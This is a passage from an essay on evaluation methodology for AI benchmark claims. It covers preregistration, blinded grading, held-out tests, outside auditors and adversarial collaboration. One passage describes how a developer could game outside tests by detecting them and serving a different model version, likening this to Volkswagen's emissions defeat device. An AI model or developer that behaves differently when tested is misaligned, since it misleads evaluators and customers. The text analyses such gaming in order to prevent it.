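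Preregistration does not reduce the overstatement if the developer can choose which registration to reveal. Hofman and colleagues note that the main registries let researchers keep a plan private until they are ready to release it. A developer could register all twenty prompts, run each one, and reveal only the plan with the best result. The score would again be 2.4 points too high, even though the time stamp would be genuine. A developer could also register a single plan and publish the score only if it beat expectations. If those expectations were accurate, its published scores would be about one point too high on average.

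Vaccaro encourages researchers to archive every input and output. A complete log would let readers count the tries and estimate the inflation themselves, but a developer that keeps its own log can leave runs out. The log is fully convincing only if someone other than the developer controls access to the tasks, and nobody controls access to a public benchmark.

Registering the plan before the model exists would prevent private trials on that model. An outside tester can do this easily, because anyone can check that the plan is older than the release. It is harder for a developer, which has to test unfinished versions of the model during training. A plan from before training may also name a harness that is out of date by launch.

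The two-stage form that Hofman and colleagues designed for prediction research suits this situation better. Before training, the researcher registers the question, the test data, the metric and the models for comparison. After tuning, but before the final test, the researcher registers the model's details, lists any changes to the first stage, and states whether anyone has already accessed the test data. A developer could do the same and register the harness in the second stage.

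Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six doctoral students in machine learning, who used it while predicting depression among teenagers from survey answers. Several would probably have tried two ways of framing the problem and kept the better one if the form had not made them commit. One student decided during training that a different way of filling in missing data would be better, but stuck to the plan. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, however, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data, even though they had just used a form meant to discourage this. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is.

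A third party could also hold the plan, as STREAM suggests. It would only have to store files, which avoids most of the cost and access problems of outside testing, and the developer could keep details of its harness confidential until launch. The third party could count how many plans the developer had filed and publish a notice if a promised result never appeared, which would bring the arrangement closer to a registered report. The third party still couldn't detect trials that the developer ran before filing.

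Following a plan strictly can also preserve a mistake. OpenAI found the harness fault in ARC-AGI-3 only after a low score puzzled its staff. A developer with a registered plan could still fix such a fault, but it should publish both scores and explain the change. Starace did much the same when crashed runs disrupted the preregistered comparison of harnesses.

### A sample registration

For the imaginary coding benchmark, a developer could file a plan like this with an outside institute:

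> The developer will test the version of Model N that customers receive. It will use all 500 tasks except those whose official repair fails on its machines. The attached list names the excluded tasks, which every model will skip. Attached files contain the harness, the full prompt, the tools, the reasoning setting and the token limit. Staff chose the prompt from twenty candidates, using 120 bug reports from other projects. Unfinished versions of Model N ran on the 500 tasks 14 times during training, and the attached log gives those scores. Each model gets five complete runs, and the headline score is its average pass@1. If a machine fails before the model submits a repair, the software restarts that attempt once. Any other unfinished attempt counts as a failure. The attached test suite grades the repairs. Two reviewers will read 50 passes and 50 failures, chosen at random, and report any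 grading errors and cheating alongside the unchanged headline score. The developer will run its previous model and one named rival under the same limits, each in the harness its maker recommends. It will claim an improvement over its previous model only if Model N leads by at least two points. By 1 June it will publish every score, whatever the result, with a log of all runs on these tasks and a list of departures from this plan.

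The two-point threshold is based on the noise in the imaginary case. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.8. If the two models were equally good at these tasks, the new one would lead by at least two points less than 1% of the time.

Most of the plan is easy to check, because a program can compare the registered files with the ones the developer used. The sentence about the 14 earlier runs is the hardest to verify, but it is also among the most informative, because engineers who have seen those results may have adjusted the model or the harness to suit the tasks.

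Following a preregistered plan exactly would not fix flaws in the benchmark itself. If the reference solutions have leaked into the training data, as with SWE-bench Verified, the score will still be too high.

The plan also covers only one benchmark. A developer could follow it exactly and still omit five other benchmarks from its launch post because the model did badly on them. To prevent that, the developer would have to register the list of benchmarks for the whole launch post, then publish a result for each one or a reason for leaving it out.

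## Blind grading, hidden tests and outside judges

A developer can file a plan, follow it exactly, and still mark its own model's answers to questions it has already read. The usual remedy is "independent evaluation", a phrase that covers three separate safeguards:

- *Blinding* keeps from graders or test designers the information that could bias them, such as which system gave an answer.
- A held-out test keeps the questions from the developer until the model has a score.
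- *Held-out adjudication* leaves the verdict to people who did not produce the results, using rules or answers that the producers do not control.

An evaluation can have blind grading, hidden tests or outside judges without having all three. In METR's study of code repairs, the graders were blinded and no developer had picked them, but the bug reports had been public for years. Chatbot Arena has all three safeguards, yet companies could still test many variants there and publish one score, because none of the safeguards limits which results are published.

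### Medical assessors who know the treatment

In a clinical trial, someone has to decide whether each patient got better. Recording a death takes little judgement, but deciding whether a wound has healed takes some, and an assessor who hopes the new treatment works may rate the patients who received it more favourably.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) measured this in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. They found 21 trials, mostly of surgery or other procedures, in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in nearly the same patients. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the blinded assessments and one from the unblinded assessments. An odds ratio here is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better.

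On average, the unblinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose blinded assessors find that half of the untreated patients and a third of the treated ones fail to heal, which is an odds ratio of 0.5. At the average ratio, unblinded assessors would get 0.32. If they agreed about the untreated patients, they would report that only 24% of the treated ones failed to heal.

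The unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among control patients, and 35% fewer among patients who got the new treatment. Because they were lenient with both groups, only the difference between those two figures exaggerates the treatment's benefit. Likewise, lenient grading of AI answers changes a comparison between models only if the grader is more lenient with one than another.

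In the median trial, changing the verdict on just 3% of patients would have removed the exaggeration. For two models with 500 answers each, 3% of the verdicts is 30 answers. If all 30 errors favoured the developer's model, its lead would be six percentage points too large. The 3% figure is a better guide for benchmarks than the 36% exaggeration of the odds ratio, which should not be subtracted from a score.

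In 2013 the same group published a companion review on outcomes that assessors rate on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. In 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, or about 68%, though the interval for the percentage was 14% to 230%. Close agreement between assessors was little protection, since the trial with the most bias used a scale on which assessors normally agree well.

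### Why the largest comparison found no effect

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) came to a different result in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, known as the MetaBLIND study. They compared trials that used blinding with trials that didn't, drawing on 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on one medical question. For blinding of the people who assessed subjective outcomes, the comparison covered 397 trials and gave a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18. An average bias as large as 0.64 is well outside that interval. The more subjective outcomes didn't show more bias either.

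Asbjørn Hróbjartsson worked on both studies, so this isn't a dispute between rival groups of researchers. The studies differ in design. When two assessors judge the same patients, the surgeons and drug doses are also the same, so little except the assessor can explain a difference, though one assessor may look at the wound and the other at a photograph. When researchers compare one trial with another, the patients, surgeons and doses can vary too.

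Such differences usually make blinding look more important than it is, because trials with unblinded assessors tend to have other weaknesses that also exaggerate benefits. Moustgaard and colleagues describe one way the opposite could happen. Trials that admit a broad range of patients and do little to make them follow the treatment may be less likely to use blinding and may also find weaker effects, which would hide exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Mistakes in classifying which trials were blinded would also make blinding look less important.

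The weakness of the same-patient design is that few trials use it. Researchers may add a second assessor mainly where they already suspect a problem. If so, 0.64 would overstate the bias in an ordinary trial.

Later evidence falls between the two. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled twelve studies of assessor blinding with yes-or-no outcomes and found a ratio of 0.82, with low confidence. Three studies that compared assessors within trials gave 0.86, with moderate confidence. For side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports no average difference between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors.

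Most likely, unblinded assessors exaggerate in some settings, and 36% is too high as a general figure. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding, partly because nobody yet knows which settings need it. A developer's employee who marks free-form answers a week before launch has a stake in the result and room for judgement, so I expect that setting to be among the worse ones.

### Who needs blinding when a program does the grading

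Some trials have no assessor to blind. In two of the 52 trials of psychological treatments in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, patients entered their main outcomes online. A benchmark's test suite also leaves no assessor to blind, because it gives the same result for a piece of code whoever wrote it.

However, a person wrote the test suite, and people edit answer keys and scoring guides ("rubrics") after seeing answers. Suppose a developer's model and a rival model each give 20 correct answers out of 500 in forms the key doesn't list. An engineer reads the rejected answers from the developer's model and extends the key to cover them. The developer's model gains four percentage points, but the rival gains only where its answers happen to take the same form. The comparison is now less fair, even though every change to the key is correct.

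To prevent this, the developer could mix both models' rejected answers, remove the models' names, and have someone rule on each answer before seeing any totals. For longer answers, whoever writes the rubric should finish it before reading any of the answers. Someone who knows the company's model is thorough but long-winded can favour it without noticing, by awarding points for thoroughness and none for brevity.

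Removing names may not be enough to blind a grader. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which the blinding had plainly failed, for example because ceramic material from the new treatment showed up on the X-rays. Models have recognisable styles, so a grader who works with one every day may recognise its answers. A model used as a grader may also give higher scores to a style it has learned to reward.

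AI developers could cheaply repeat the same-patient experiment by giving the same 300 answers to two groups of graders, telling only one group which model wrote each answer, and comparing the marks. METR blinded all of its maintainers, so its study can't show how much difference the blinding made.

### CASP, a contest with answers nobody has published

Protein researchers have combined hidden answers with outside judges since 1994. Their contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), tests how well computer programs predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Before it began, groups mostly demonstrated their methods on proteins whose shapes they could look up. CASP takes place every two years:

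1. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just worked out, or soon will, and have not published.
2. Over several months, the organisers release the sequences. Automatic servers get about three days for each protein, and human teams about three weeks.
3. Each team can submit up to five predictions per protein, but has to number them, and the main rankings generally use the first.
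4. Software lays each prediction over the laboratory's structure and measures how far apart they are.
5. Assessors who have not entered the contest examine the results, which carry group numbers instead of names, and rank the groups.
6. The organisers reveal the results at a meeting in December, and the assessors publish their analyses.

The main measure, GDT, is the average of the percentages of the protein's amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 99, the prediction scores 83.5.

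CASP makes its questions, the sequences, public, but the answers stay secret in a few laboratories' unpublished files. Each team runs its own software on its own computers, with any method and as much computing as it can afford. Teams get no scores to tune on until the round is over, and the numbering rule stops them from claiming their luckiest prediction afterwards.

These rules made an extraordinary result believable in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, entered as group 427, achieved a median GDT of 92.4, far ahead of everyone else. Some organisers wondered whether it had cheated, so the assessor Andrei Lupas tested it on a protein whose structure nobody could have leaked, because nobody knew it. His own laboratory had failed to determine the structure for ten years. AlphaFold's prediction let the laboratory solve it from data it already had.

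CASP's format needs a steady supply of questions whose answers will soon exist, and a scoring measure that leaves little room for dispute. Forecasting questions fit well. So do reports of unfixed bugs, although evaluators would have to wait for the official fix and its tests, and developers can't easily delay a launch post that long. CASP also doesn't separate the effect of a better model from that of a bigger computing budget, so it measures what a team can achieve with all its resources.

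### The same gold medal from two panels of judges

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six new problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The answers are written proofs worth seven points each, and both companies reported a score of 35 out of 42. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI recruited three former medallists, who marked each of its model's proofs independently and then had to agree.

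The gold medal threshold that year was exactly 35, so losing one point would have turned either gold into silver. Thang Luong, who led DeepMind's team, argued that nobody could claim a medal without the official marking guidelines, which the organisers had not released.

The matching scores don't show that the two panels were equally strict, because they marked different proofs. OpenAI's proofs could have been slightly worse and its judges slightly more lenient. One score from each panel is also too little to estimate how much either panel's scores would vary. The problems left judges little room to be lenient, since a complete and correct proof earns all seven points. Panels that mark business reports or medical advice have far more discretion, so agreement at the Olympiad is weak evidence about how they would mark.

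Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician who suspects a lenient mark can check them for gaps. This supports OpenAI's score more than the medallists' reputations do. A fairer test of the judges would have each panel mark both sets of proofs with the names removed, mixed with students' work that contains known errors.

Outside judges also see only what a company hands in. The Olympiad's president said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they used or whether people had helped. The judges could not know how many draft proofs each system had discarded, or whether another company had tried the problems, done badly and not reported it.

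A proof written in a language that a computer can check doesn't need a panel to grade it. DeepMind used one such language, Lean, for part of its 2024 Olympiad entry. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, so someone still had to judge whether the translations were faithful.

### How hidden tests weaken

Each use of a held-out test reveals a little about its answers. If the test has 500 pass-or-fail tasks, the total score can take 501 values, so it reveals at most about nine yes-or-no facts about the answers, while a list of results for each task can reveal 500. An outside tester who reports only the total therefore keeps the test usable for much longer, but the developer can't investigate the model's failures.

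Test questions are harder to protect than scores, because an outsider normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model. Bucknall and colleagues note that some companies promise certain customers that they will retain no data, but that it is unclear whether outside testers get this promise or could verify it. To address this problem, the creators of ARC-AGI made a separate "semi-private" set for models they can reach only through a developer's servers, and tested OpenAI's o3 on it to avoid exposing the fully private set.

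A developer can also exploit a test without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some of the company's cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed, and let the cars pollute more at all other times. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when an outsider is testing and controls which version of the model replies. Testers therefore need proof that the version they tested is the one customers get.

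Whoever pays for a hidden test may have access to its questions, as OpenAI did with many FrontierMath problems. Outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see. FrontierMath's faulty problems stayed in the test until its owner reviewed them, and readers have to rely on CAISI's own account of PortBench's quality. Publishing old questions after a fixed period would let others check them, but the owner would then need new questions, and the new scores might not be comparable with the old ones.

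### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the conflict between a model's owner and its evaluator. P_M is the information the owner wants to keep private, and R_M is the information the owner requires. P_E and R_E are the corresponding sets for the evaluator. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty, meaning that each side requires some information the other wants to keep private.

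A tester may want the exact model version, a version without safety training, the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or access to the training data to check for contamination. The developer has commercial reasons to refuse most of these. The developer also wants assurance that the tester is staying within agreed limits and handling secrets safely. The simplest way to check is to monitor the tester's queries, but this reveals the hidden test questions to the developer.

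Bucknall and colleagues suggest three ways out:

- A neutral intermediary could see everything and pass each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to trust the intermediary.
- Cryptography could prove facts about a test without revealing its contents. Existing methods mostly protect the model, and they assume that its owner can see the whole audit. Bucknall and colleagues knew of none that would prove a developer isn't logging the questions.
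- Secure hardware could run the model and the test together in a sealed part of a chip. An early demonstration worked for benchmarks, but it revealed the model's architecture to the tester.

Much of the problem disappears with an open-weight model because the tester can download it and run it privately, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented servers. CASP avoids the problem by keeping the model with its owner and using public questions.

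Bucknall and colleagues also consider two objections to secrecy. The first is that the public may need to see an evaluation to judge its quality. They reply that an accreditation body could inspect testers on the public's behalf. The second is that a developer that knows the tester's methods can help. Anthropic said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that deeper access would bring many of the same benefits and leave the tester more independent, though the tester would have to rediscover some of what the developer already knows.

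### Having outsiders run the launch tests

The person who wrote OpenAI's post on the flaws of SWE-bench Verified has proposed that outside organisations, rather than developers, produce all launch scores. A company would give one of these organisations access to a nearly final model at least a week before release and list the evaluations it wants. The organisation would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results at launch. If the company preferred its own harness, the organisation would run the model in that as well and report both scores.

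Reporting both scores would settle many arguments about harnesses, since readers could use whichever one suits their purpose. ARC Prize did something close to this when it published GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses. The scores differed by 36 points at maximum effort.

The proposal still lets the company pick the evaluations, which is a large gap because the company could order only those on which it expects to do well. Running a fixed core of tests on every model and listing the company's choices separately would help.

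Crash testing is the main precedent. Euro NCAP has rated new cars since 1997, and carmakers take part voluntarily because good ratings sell cars. At first they objected that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it five months later. Euro NCAP has changed its tests many times since, but it documents the changes and warns against comparing ratings from different eras.

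Advance knowledge of the test is a bigger problem in AI evaluation than in car crash testing. Strengthening a car for a known crash test makes it safer in that kind of crash, but training a model on known questions may improve only its answers to those questions. AI testers therefore need secrecy that crash testers can mostly do without.

Cost is another objection. Running 500 tasks five times in each of two setups takes 5,000 attempts. At an assumed $2 per attempt, that costs $10,000 for one model on one benchmark, or $250,000 if longer tasks cost $50 per attempt. A launch post may include dozens of benchmarks and several rival models. A week may also be too short to find out that a harness is broken.

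Outside testers also need funding that doesn't make them dependent on the companies they test. The proposal calls for nonprofit testers funded by companies, governments and donors, with no funder large enough to be indispensable and no company seats on the board. Financial auditing gives some reason for doubt. American companies had used outside auditors for decades before the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, after which Congress created a separate board to oversee the auditors.

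Companies that benefit from flattering scores have little reason to volunteer for outside evaluation. The proposal relies on them joining either because they would look evasive once another company had joined, or because large customers and governments refused to sign contracts without outside results. In the meantime, under the proposal, developers would agree on shared methods for public benchmarks and publish a joint report.

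In December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors, but for safety monitoring rather than for checking capability results. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House announced that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By the same date, the companies are to announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

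The published commitments concern what models might do and how companies supervise them. They do not mention benchmark scores, so an auditor could fulfil them without checking any number in a launch post. The companies also choose their own auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges add dates to an accord from September. At the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

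## Adversarial collaboration between developers and sceptics

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance on which results would support each side. Audits and preregistration don't require this agreement. An auditor can confirm that a model scored 73% on a set of bug reports, and the developer and its critics can still disagree about whether that score means the model can do a programmer's work. A developer can also preregister and follow a plan that its critics thought irrelevant from the start.

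The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to "angry science", his term in the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* for the usual exchange of hostile critiques and replies. He first tried something like it with his wife, Anne Treisman, when they disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. She would agree beforehand that a certain result would contradict her theory, and he would then run the experiment and get that result. Within minutes she would find a good reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she did the same to him, he rejected her result just as quickly.

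It is hard to foresee which extra assumption would rescue a theory from a bad result, but much easier to find one once the result is known. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit". A benchmark team explaining a disappointing score has the same advantage, so it matters that both sides write down their interpretations before they see the results.

### Linda the bank teller

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) used adversarial collaboration to study a well-known puzzle. Linda is 31 and outspoken, and she cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had concluded that people judge by resemblance to a stereotype.

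Ralph Hertwig suspected the wording. When people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists", some may count everyone who is either. He proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he expected to remove the error. Kahneman expected the error to remain. Barbara Mellers, the neutral arbiter, collected the data, with separate groups of students judging each description. These are the average estimates out of 100:

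| Experiment | Bank tellers | Both, joined by "and" | Both, joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One unrelated category alongside | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. No other category (Hertwig's idea) | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Five other categories, ranked first (Kahneman's idea) | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the first experiment, the result for the wording "and are" matched Kahneman's prediction. But both men had expected a third wording, "who are", to remove the error, and it didn't. The second experiment came out as Hertwig had predicted, to Kahneman's complete surprise, and the error reappeared in the third.

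They eventually agreed that other categories on the page prompt people to compare, which makes the error more likely. They still disagreed about how people think when they compare, and about whether the ambiguity of "and" contributes. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later ran a replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. According to the summary by FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, they found the error again with the Linda problem and found no support for the ambiguity explanation.

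Mellers and colleagues also published a protocol. The arbiter records each side's predictions, controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. Both sides accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more. Mellers and colleagues called the method new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done much the same earlier.

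All three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations gave messy results, and both sides had made wrong predictions. He came to think this was a good sign. Researchers tend to choose experiments that will favour their own view, even when they hide nothing, and an adversary pushes for experiments that might contradict it. In AI evaluations, a sceptic who did this would directly counter the test-choice gap.

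### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. In *global neuronal workspace theory*, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. In *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how a network influences itself, and supporters place that network mainly at the back of the brain.

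Supporters of both theories designed the study with a group of neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, and preregistered three predictions with criteria for passing and failing. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The study had 256 participants, who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity by one of three methods. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, reported the results:

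| Prediction about | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain holds what a person sees | Prefrontal cortex: held the category (such as face or object), but mostly not the orientation | Back of the brain: held both |
| Activity while an image is visible | Prefrontal bursts when it appears and disappears: the second burst was missing | Sustained activity at the back: found, but not for orientation |
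| Which areas synchronise | Visual areas briefly with prefrontal cortex: found only in exploratory analyses | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts: not found |

The most damaging result for workspace theory was the missing burst. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although the same analysis detected it at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. For integrated information theory, the most damaging result was the lack of sustained synchronisation, though few electrodes covered one of the relevant areas.

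The consortium declined to name a winner, and the plan let each camp publish its own interpretation. Supporters of workspace theory have since done so, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*. Kahneman had predicted that theorists in such projects would go back on their promise to take unwelcome results seriously. A rival interpretation doesn't prove him right, but the design made one easy to offer. The study tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could change the location and keep the mathematical core.

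A test that everyone can accept may also miss their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another collaboration on consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of peripheral claims. A developer and a sceptic could likewise agree on a benchmark that neither considers important.

### How much people change their minds

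In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The institute's earlier forecasting tournament had revealed large disagreements between such groups.

The participants saw much new information and many opposing arguments, yet their views moved little. In an article reposted by Ethical Psychology, the journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement doesn't come from differences in information or a lack of exposure to other views. Some of the disagreement may be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years.

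Nobody can run an experiment on the next century, so those participants had only arguments to go on. A dispute about what a model can do now is easier to settle, because results can arrive within days. Even so, few people switch sides because of data. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 collaborations, nearly all of them experimental. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results had favoured the other side more than their own.

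Most also said the work was harder than usual and the result better, and 27 of the 29 would do it again. But all 29 came from projects that had been published or were nearly finished, so people whose collaborations collapsed are missing from the sample.

### The argument over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A 2025 dispute over reasoning models shows what a developer and a critic could have settled before testing. The sceptics ran the test, and their mistakes lowered the scores. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave other companies' models puzzles of increasing size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, often around eight disks, and the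 models wrote less reasoning as they neared that point. The researchers suggested that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the test was at fault. Lawsen credited most of the writing to Claude Opus, a model related to one of those tested. The argument depended on three choices that the two sides could have agreed on in advance.

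The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so these models could not write out a solution for 13. Apple's researchers later removed the sizes above 12. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. Lawsen replied that models cut their answers short because they predict that the full answers will be too long.

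Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Output limits therefore explain the failures on the biggest puzzles but probably not the original collapse.

Apple's researchers tested models on some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted every attempt as a failure. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three. The researchers later dropped those puzzles but argued that their conclusion stood because most models already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 moves.

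Gemini did much better on solvable versions. It had little trouble with the two-person boat that Apple had used for three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs, but with a boat for four, which makes the puzzle far easier. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues made only ten attempts per setting, on a model Apple hadn't tested. They also had some funding from Google's charity.

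Apple's program counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It will solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but only 8% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a collapse in ability. This doesn't fully explain the results, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but often made early mistakes with eight.

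Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reported very high accuracy from a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues objected that such programs are probably in the training data. They had also given models the solution method, and the models still couldn't carry it out for large puzzles. Lawsen was testing whether a model knows the method, while Shojaee and colleagues were testing whether it can follow the method for hundreds of steps. Both tests are reasonable, and if the two sides had planned the study together, they could have run both and agreed beforehand what each result would mean for "reasoning".

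A joint plan would also have caught a mismatch in a fourth puzzle, where the instructions were to find the shortest solution but any valid one counted as correct. Most of these checks needed only arithmetic or a careful reader who wanted the test to fail.

### A protocol for AI

Suppose the developer of Model N claims that it can handle routine bug repairs, and a sceptic thinks its benchmark score comes from familiar code and lenient tests. They could agree to the following:

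1. Each side nominates 100 bug reports from after the model's training data ended. An arbiter whom both accept holds the reports, and checks that each bug is fixable from its description and that the tests accept more than one sound repair.
2. The model runs once in the developer's harness and once in a plain one chosen by the sceptic. Both get the same token budget, set well above what the longest known repair needs.
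3. Maintainers judge the repairs without knowing who wrote them. Human repairs are mixed in, because METR's maintainers rejected about a third of those.
4. The developer predicts that maintainers will accept at least 50% of the repairs from its own harness, and the sceptic predicts at most 30%. Below 35%, the developer will withdraw the claim. Above 45%, the sceptic will accept it. Both agree now that anything in between leaves the question open.
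5. Both sides write down how they would explain a result they don't expect. The arbiter keeps these notes and publishes them with the scores.
6. Each side may propose one follow-up test within two weeks. The arbiter publishes everything after eight weeks, even if one side has pulled out.

The acceptance rate over 200 repairs has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the predictions are far enough apart for one run to distinguish them. The plain harness shows how much of the result depends on the developer's software, though its results aren't used to decide the claim.

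The fourth step, which ordinary preregistration lacks, requires the sceptic to name a score that would be good enough. A developer working alone can register a threshold that its critics would never accept as evidence. Naming the score also stops critics from demanding a higher one after every success.

### Speed and willingness

The obvious objection to adversarial collaboration is that it takes too long. The Cogitate Consortium reports that its project took seven years from a first meeting in March 2018 to publication. By comparison, OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-Bench Pro after five months. An AI test needs no brain scans, and most of the delay would come from negotiation. The two sides could therefore agree on a procedure once and have the arbiter collect new bug reports for each model. Developers would still usually publish a launch-day score before the joint result was ready. The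 method is better suited to recurring claims, such as that benchmark gains carry over to real software work, than to a claim that a model leads a rival by two points.

Getting developers and sceptics to take part is the harder problem. Isch and colleagues suspect that scholars who doubt their own theories are especially reluctant to do so, and a company has more to lose than a scholar. A company can sell a product for months on a vague claim of "human-level coding", but if it fails a test whose terms it agreed to, every competitor can quote the result. Some critics also have an audience that expects them to stay critical. A developer could avoid these problems by choosing a mild sceptic, so readers would need to know who else had offered to take part and on what terms.

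A developer's refusal to take part is only weak evidence that it expects to fail, since it can't accept every invitation and the terms may be unfair. A sceptic who publishes the proposed tasks, budget and thresholds at least lets readers judge whether the offer was reasonable.

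## How to discount a self-run result

No study supports discounting every developer's score by the same percentage. The measured gaps range from about one point on GPQA Diamond to more than ten points on some coding tests, and differences in harness or model version may explain many of the largest gaps. A 10% discount would be too large for most multiple-choice scores and much too small for a claim that a model can do a programmer's job.

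### Start with the claim

A launch post that reports 80% on SWE-bench Verified could be making any of these claims:

- The model scores 80% on this test. The correction is for anything that would stop a careful outsider from getting 80% on the same tasks.
- The model is better than its rivals. Faults that raise every model's score equally cancel out, so the correction is for differences in how the developer treated the models.
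- The model can do this kind of work. The correction also has to cover the score-to-ability gap, which is often the largest part.

Medical statisticians make a similar distinction. In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues separate internal bias, which comes from faults in how researchers ran a study, from external bias, which arises when the patients, doses or outcomes differ from those the decision is about. They write a short protocol for an idealised version of each study with no internal faults. They then compare the real study with the idealised one to identify internal bias, and the idealised one with the question they want to answer to identify external bias.

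The idealised version of the imaginary benchmark would use all 500 tasks, one attempt at each, and a harness tuned on other tasks by people with no stake in the result. Internal bias is the difference between the reported score and the score from that version. External bias is the difference between that version and a programmer's ordinary week, and it matters only for the claim about real work.

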